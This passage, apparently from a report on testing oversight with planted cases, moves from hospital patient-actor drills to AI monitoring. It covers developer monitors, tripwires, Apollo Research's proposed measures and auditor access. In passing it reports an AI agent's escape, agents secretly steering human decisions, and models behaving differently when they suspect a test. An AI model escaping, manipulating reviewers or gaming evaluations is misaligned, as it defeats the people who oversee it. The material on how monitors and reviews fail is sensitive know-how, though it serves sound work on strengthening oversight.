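To pass, staff had to give the actor a mask and isolate them from other people. They did so in 78 per cent of the drills, though 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least once. When staff asked about recent travel, 88 per cent of the drills succeeded, compared with 21 per cent when they didn't ask. Careful staff may be more likely both to ask and to isolate, so asking may not account for the whole gap, but it is still the first thing for a hospital to check.

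The latest round used a harder case. Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, describe 73 drills between January and June 2026, most of them in New York City. The actor had a cough, a fever and pink eye after trying to rescue a sick duck, which pointed to avian influenza. The percentages show how often each type of site completed each step:

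| Type of site | Drills | Masked | Isolated | Both | Infection-control team told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 42 | 86% | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Hospital outpatient clinics | 19 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 68% |
| Urgent care centres | 12 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| All | 73 | 82% | 71% | 60% | 55% |

Emergency departments and urgent care centres did similarly well overall but failed at different steps. The emergency departments usually provided a mask but often had trouble with isolation, while the urgent care centres isolated every patient but did not give a mask to a third of them. A single pass rate for each site would not have shown which step to fix. Twelve drills are too few to say much about urgent care in general.

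Staff asked about symptoms in 93 per cent of the drills, but at the initial assessment they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10 per cent. They had questions ready for the diseases they expected. If staff never asked, the actor told the clinician about the duck anyway, so some sites could still learn of the contact after missing it at the initial assessment. Clinicians identified the risk of avian influenza in 63 per cent of the drills where evaluators recorded whether they did.

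The drills did not fully test whether staff passed the concern on. A site passed if staff masked and isolated the actor, however long that took and whether or not they told anyone else. The figure for telling the infection-control team includes cases where staff only planned to do so, because a drill could end before they made the call. At most 40 of the 73 drills could therefore have succeeded at every step, although 44 passed.

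The success rate of a drill depends heavily on what counts as a pass. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that 49 of 50 drills at community health centres in New York succeeded. But a centre passed if its staff either gave a mask to the actor posing as a patient or referred the actor to the medical team as a possible infection risk. This tests roughly the first link of the chain, so the result doesn't show whether anything happened afterwards.

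These studies are good evidence that drills find gaps, but weaker evidence that drills close them. Between the 2016 and 2026 rounds, the median time to isolation rose from 8.5 to 11 minutes, and the pass rate fell from 78 to 60 per cent. The diseases and many of the sites were different, so this doesn't show that hospitals got worse, but it also doesn't show a clear improvement after ten years of drills. A better study would drill a random half of the hospitals every few months, then test all of them with a new scenario.

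### What AI developers test

Developers have published tests of their monitors but very little about how they respond to alerts. According to Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Apollo has tested automated reviewers made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work and measured how many the reviewers missed. Such a test does not cover what happens after the software raises a flag.

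Organisations can easily overstate the scope of a test. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and corrected it three days later to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The distinction matters because a component can work perfectly while another part of the system discards its flags.

In its August report, OpenAI said it was adding automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work. It was also adding tripwires, which are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. These test the equipment, but OpenAI could also use them to test its staff. A tester could touch a decoy password without warning the staff on call, then measure how long they took to find the right run and stop it. The company's planned tool for halting every evaluation of a given type also needs a stop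 test, so that the staff are tested as well as the equipment.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. These commitments don't show how quickly an organisation would report a problem. Anthropic could test this by planting an incident at one of them, with the agreement of one person there, and measuring how long the organisation takes to report it.

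### Apollo Research's proposals

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed that developers report several measures to the US government. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn the measures into a common standard, and independent assessors to check the results.

One proposed measure is the share of planted flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a piece of code, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Testers would plant flaws across all of the agents' activity, including parts the monitors may not cover, so that gaps in coverage would count as misses. Other fields already run similar tests. American airport security projects images of weapons onto the X-ray screens that staff are watching, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the assessors already know.

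This measure would test human reviewers as well as monitors, but a single combined figure would not show which had failed. Few planted flaws might reach a person, so the reviewers also need test cases placed directly in their queue. At Anthropic, which reviews about 50 cases a week, planting five a week would give 30 tests in six weeks. These would also take up a tenth of the reviewers' time unless the company added more.

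The measure also stops at detection, so a case where a reviewer catches a backdoor and reports it to a manager who does nothing still counts as a success.

Another proposed measure, *time-to-review-and-patch*, adds the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. For OpenAI's September escape, those times were 15 minutes, three minutes and two and a half hours. Developers should publish the separate times as well as the total, because the total doesn't show which stage was slow. In this case, a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes. Developers should also include unresolved flags, which an average closing time leaves out. Pistillo and colleagues want separate figures for flags that AI agents resolve without a person, which would stop a company from improving its figures by taking people out of the process.

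Pistillo and colleagues' measures for decisions apply to choices that a company has reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. Testers would give these people deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many they overrule. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. To judge the agents' influence, a reader would also need to know how often people would have chosen the same options without an agent.

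A test that counts how many proposals a manager overrules needs to include sound proposals as well as flawed ones. Otherwise, a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Apollo Research already runs tests of this kind for developers, so it could benefit if governments required them. This is a good reason to involve other organisations in designing the standard, but Apollo is still right that tests for human reviewers are lacking.

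### Whether a reviewer can change the outcome

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations test *reviewing power*, meaning whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to make their own judgment. They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on a case, how many planted errors they catch, and how often they overrule or escalate a recommendation. Because a reviewer can catch every planted error and still have no influence, someone should check afterwards whether the reviewers were able to change the outcome.

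Planted errors can also help show whether a high approval rate, like that of the Spanish police officers who used VioGén, reflects a good system or careless review. If the agency's reviewers approve 98 per cent of the software's real decisions and catch 90 per cent of the planted errors, the software is probably doing well. If they catch only 10 per cent, their approvals are weak evidence that it is.

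The last check, which is easy to forget, is of the reviewer's control. Gaube and colleagues argue that intervening requires both the understanding to see a problem and enough control to act on it. The agency can test control by asking a reviewer to reverse a made-up claimant's rejection, then checking whether the rejection letter still goes to the print queue. It could also have a reviewer recommend a hold when her manager would prefer to carry on, and see whose view prevails. An honest result is harder to get from this second test, because the manager may behave better if he suspects it. In that case, a forward trace of past disagreements would be more reliable than a drill.

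### What outside auditors can see

An outside auditor has less reason to want a good result, but often depends on the company for evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of automating AI research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on evidence from an earlier METR review. That evidence included five passages missing from the public version of the report METR was then reviewing, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original and updated reviews of the February section, with an appendix on how they differ, and recommends that readers use the original. Publishing both lets outsiders see whether an auditor's opinion softened after it heard from the company.

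That access is enough to test whether a company's written argument holds together, but not whether a concern gets through. To test that, the auditor needs to choose the sample of concerns herself from the raw records, because if the company picks the forty cases, it will probably pick ones with tidy paperwork. She also needs to speak to the people who handled the concerns and plant some test concerns of her own.

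The company can also narrow the scope of an audit. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to one week of the Hugging Face episode, which excluded every earlier warning. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of a developer so far, most of the decisive evidence did not appear in the public version. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was also dropped midway. An agreement signed before the work begins could set the scope and protect the auditor's right to publish, including on what the auditor could not examine.

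### When people know it is a test

People who suspect a test tend to do better than usual. Before the 2026 hospital drills, each site's coordinator received a one-page handout on avian influenza, and the organisers encouraged sites to train their staff. Some staff may also have realised a drill was under way. Kyaw and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it probably made the results look better than they would on an ordinary day. Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about their proposal, and add that AI models also behave differently when they suspect a test. The result of a test that uses a planted concern is therefore best read as an upper limit on everyday performance.

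Reviewers can also learn to recognise tests, for example if every planted claim arrives on a Monday with unusually complete payroll records. Testers can make planted cases harder to spot by adapting real cases from previous years and keeping their typing errors and missing pages. They can then ask reviewers to guess which of twenty cases were planted. If the guesses are much better than chance, the test scores don't measure how reviewers handle ordinary work.

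Managers can also improve the figures by choosing easy scenarios, holding drills on quiet afternoons, or repeating a scenario until everybody passes. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the scenario and the date. The agency should also keep some scenarios unused, because staff who have passed the same drill six times may have learned only that drill.

Punishing people for failed drills gives them a reason to find out in advance when the next one is. It also encourages reviewers to escalate everything, which would improve their score but send the official too many false alarms. The agency should count needless escalations as well as missed ones, and respond to a failed drill by repairing the link that failed.

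The worst side effect would be a reviewer mistaking a real fault for another test. If the agency plants nine wrongful rejections in a sample and the real software produces nine the following week, she may dismiss them. Staff should therefore treat every concern as real until the controller tells them otherwise. The official who can stop the software must be able to reach the controller by phone at any hour, so that she can check within a minute, before she acts, whether the fault is real or part of a drill.
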